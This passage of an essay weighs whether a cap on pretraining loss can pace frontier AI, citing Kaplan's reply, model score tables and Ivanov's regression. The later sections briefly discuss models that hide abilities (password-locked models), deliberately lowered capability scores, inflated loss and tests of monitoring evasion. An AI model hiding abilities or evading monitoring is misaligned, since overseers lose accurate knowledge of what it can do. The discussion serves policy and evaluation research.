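Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the disclosure and adds Anthropic's own loss curve, though only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a base model will be, but he objects to using loss as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, gives the scores he cites from Anthropic's index.

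| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. A cap at a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do but no maximum.

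The four OpenAI scores also help separate the effect of a better base model from that of reasoning training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are chat models on different base models, and o3 is a reasoning model on a base model much like GPT-4o's. The better base model added 10 points, and reasoning training added 22. If the two effects are additive, a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5's base model would score 159. A much higher score would show that reinforcement learning gets more out of a better base model, as Pachocki's picture suggests. A score near o3's 149 would suggest that reinforcement learning had made up for most of what the weaker base model lacked. The estimate is rough because the two chat models didn't have identical post-training.

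At a rate of 10 points for each 0.028 fall in loss, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o corresponds to a fall of about 0.06. Pretraining would have taken nearly three years to lower loss that much at OpenAI's pace before 2026, but would take about five months at its pace since then. These estimates are based on a single pair of models and assume a linear relationship between loss and score, but they show why the same gain from reinforcement learning could dominate progress in 2024 and be one of several contributions in 2026.

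### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers were already comparing later improvements with pretraining before reasoning models existed. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement. If f(C) is a model's score with pretraining compute C, and g(C) is its score with the improvement added, the gain is the number x for which

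f(xC) = g(C).

For example, suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a test score. A prompt that adds 7 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5, and one that adds 13 points has a gain of about 20.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed prompting, tool use, fine-tuning and other methods of improving a model after pretraining. Most improved performance on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Their one-time cost was usually less than 1% of the original training cost. This was early evidence that pretraining compute alone is a poor guide to what a product can do.

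Compute-equivalent gain doesn't show how an improvement works. The maths model that gets 80% of its answers right but usually forgets the box around them scores 2%, and one line in the prompt could raise its score to 80%. If we assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, that would count as a compute-equivalent gain of more than ten million, although the model learned no mathematics. The result also applies only to the test the researchers used. A calculator may match the effect of a lot of extra compute on arithmetic but make no difference on translation.

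### Nineteen open models

Kaplan's comparison uses a handful of models that he chose to make a point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same pattern in all the reasoning models that had a public Epoch score and a published base model. This gave 19 models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. (Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine.) Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

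index score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The number c, the yearly rise in score between models with equal loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Over the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so c was 52% of their yearly improvement, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

Ivanov used losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice hardly affected the 52%. This makes it less likely that measuring on code seriously distorts such comparisons, as Ord worried, but Ivanov didn't check the code that OpenAI used or the drop it found in 2026.

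The estimate may overstate the effect of later training because loss is an imperfect measure of how good a base model is. If two models have the same measured loss but the newer one learned more mathematics in pretraining, the regression attributes the difference to the release date. Newer models usually have better base models, so this error tends to raise c. Developers of open models can also train them on answers from stronger closed models, which helps weaker models but not the strongest one.

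The estimate may also be too low, because all 19 models were already reasoning models, so the regression leaves out the initial jump from chat models to reasoning models. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 shows how large that jump can be.

The 52% also comes from dividing two different kinds of trend, since the 6.9 points describe improvement across all 19 models and the 13.3 points describe only record scores. Ivanov reports that calculating it in other ways, such as with models from a single company, could change the estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the margins of error of those alternatives.

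Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would move people and computers from pretraining to post-training. It might also be larger, because developers kept applying their new methods to better base models during those 18 months, and the regression assumes that the methods would have helped the old ones just as much. If post-training can only draw out what a base model contains, the yearly gain at a fixed loss should shrink as less remains to draw out. Several years of steady gains on one unchanged base model would count against that view.

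### What could produce a gain at equal loss

The 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 show that something after pretraining matters, provided the two really share a base model. They don't show whether that was elicitation, a new ability or longer thinking when answering. (Two models with equal losses may also have different base models, since extra pretraining on contest maths would barely change the loss on a company's source code. SemiAnalysis' report makes this unlikely for GPT-4o and o1, but nothing similar rules it out for the Claude models.)

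Longer thinking is the easiest of these to test. GPT-4o usually answers immediately, while o1 may write thousands of tokens first. A fair comparison would run both with the same length limits. Suppose the models score as follows (these numbers are invented).

| | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 30% | 35% |
| After reasoning training | 40% | 70% |

Training raises the score from 30% to 40% when answers must be short, and allowing longer answers without training raises it to 35%. Together they raise it to 70%, a gain of 40 points, 25 of which appear only when the model has both. It would therefore be wrong to credit the whole gain to either training or length, since training mostly taught the model to use the extra length.

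Some evidence suggests that loss and thinking time affect different things. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that finished models whose base models had lower loss tend to perform better when they can't write out their reasoning. Loss may therefore be a better guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning than to what it can do with a long scratchpad. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 when both have to answer immediately would test this, and the order of their scores might well reverse.

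To distinguish elicitation from a new ability, researchers would have to sample the base model many times with a good prompt, allowing it as many tokens in total as the trained model uses. They could then calculate an index from whether each model ever solves a problem, instead of from its average score. If the 15.5-point gap disappeared at a practical number of attempts, o1's advantage would be mostly elicitation. If the gap remained, the problems that only o1 solved would be candidates for new abilities.

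Researchers comparing two models would also need to rule out familiarity with the tests, either by giving both models the same practice or by using only benchmarks written after both were trained.

OpenAI and Anthropic could run all of these comparisons on their own models, but neither has published them. Many of Ivanov's 19 models have public base models, so outsiders could run the comparisons on those. That would be more informative than fitting another trend to different models, because it would compare each trained model with its own base model.

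### Which trainings a limit should count

A limit on pretraining alone depends on the assumption that a base model's loss bounds what later training can achieve. The published data don't support that assumption over the range of losses seen so far. Even if later training only elicits abilities the base model already has, that bound may be too high for the limit to be useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an assessment for the AI Futures Project, considers it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could help build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

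A cap meant to restrict what finished models can do should therefore count supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. How to count them depends partly on whether they elicit abilities or create them. If a few hundred examples bring out a dangerous ability, anyone with the weights can bring it out, so the limit should already apply to the base model. If the ability takes months of reinforcement learning on thousands of processors, having the base model isn't enough, so it makes sense to count that run separately. With distillation, the student's own training may be short and use little compute, so a limit also has to account for the teacher.

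Training compute wouldn't be a reliable substitute. Kaplan's post repeats a disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates had been much higher. Better methods had made up for the lower compute, and a fixed limit on operations would miss such improvements.

Any agreed measure will also give companies a reason to score badly on it. Kaplan warns that a developer can move the loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the evaluation. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that assigns a probability of zero to every token containing the letter Z, which makes its loss infinite. A milder version would be harder to spot. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives those tokens a probability of 10^−12, its loss rises by about 0.028, which is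 the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train the model a little further on ordinary text, which would undo the change. They are less sure what to do about a company that changes its tokenizer, or starts predicting several tokens at once, for reasons that might be legitimate.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on loss would lead companies to improve their models by putting more reinforcement learning into smaller base models, which he thinks might be more dangerous than the training the cap prevents. Larsen and colleagues worry about an overhang: if companies kept discovering better pretraining methods without using them, capabilities could jump as soon as someone lifted, broke or evaded the cap. They would therefore also limit research on such methods. They still favour Pachocki's proposal, because even a temporary slowdown provides extra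 time and an incomplete standard can be improved. They think a cap that ignores post-training is incomplete, but harmful only if it displaces a better one.

Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measurements: a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. These measurements would have detected the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But a company can make a capability score too low, just as it can make the loss too high, for instance by releasing a model that follows test formats poorly or by giving it little time to think. Before accepting a low score, evaluators would have to set a generous token budget, try good prompts and do some fine-tuning of their own. Experiments with password-locked models suggest that fine-tuning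 on a few good examples is often enough to bring out a hidden ability, although weak examples can leave much of it hidden.

Loss still has one practical advantage over an index, because developers can forecast a base model's loss before they start an expensive run but can measure its capabilities only after training it. A limit could allow or forbid a pretraining run based on the forecast, then require tests at regular intervals during reinforcement learning, when the model's loss no longer shows how capable it is becoming.
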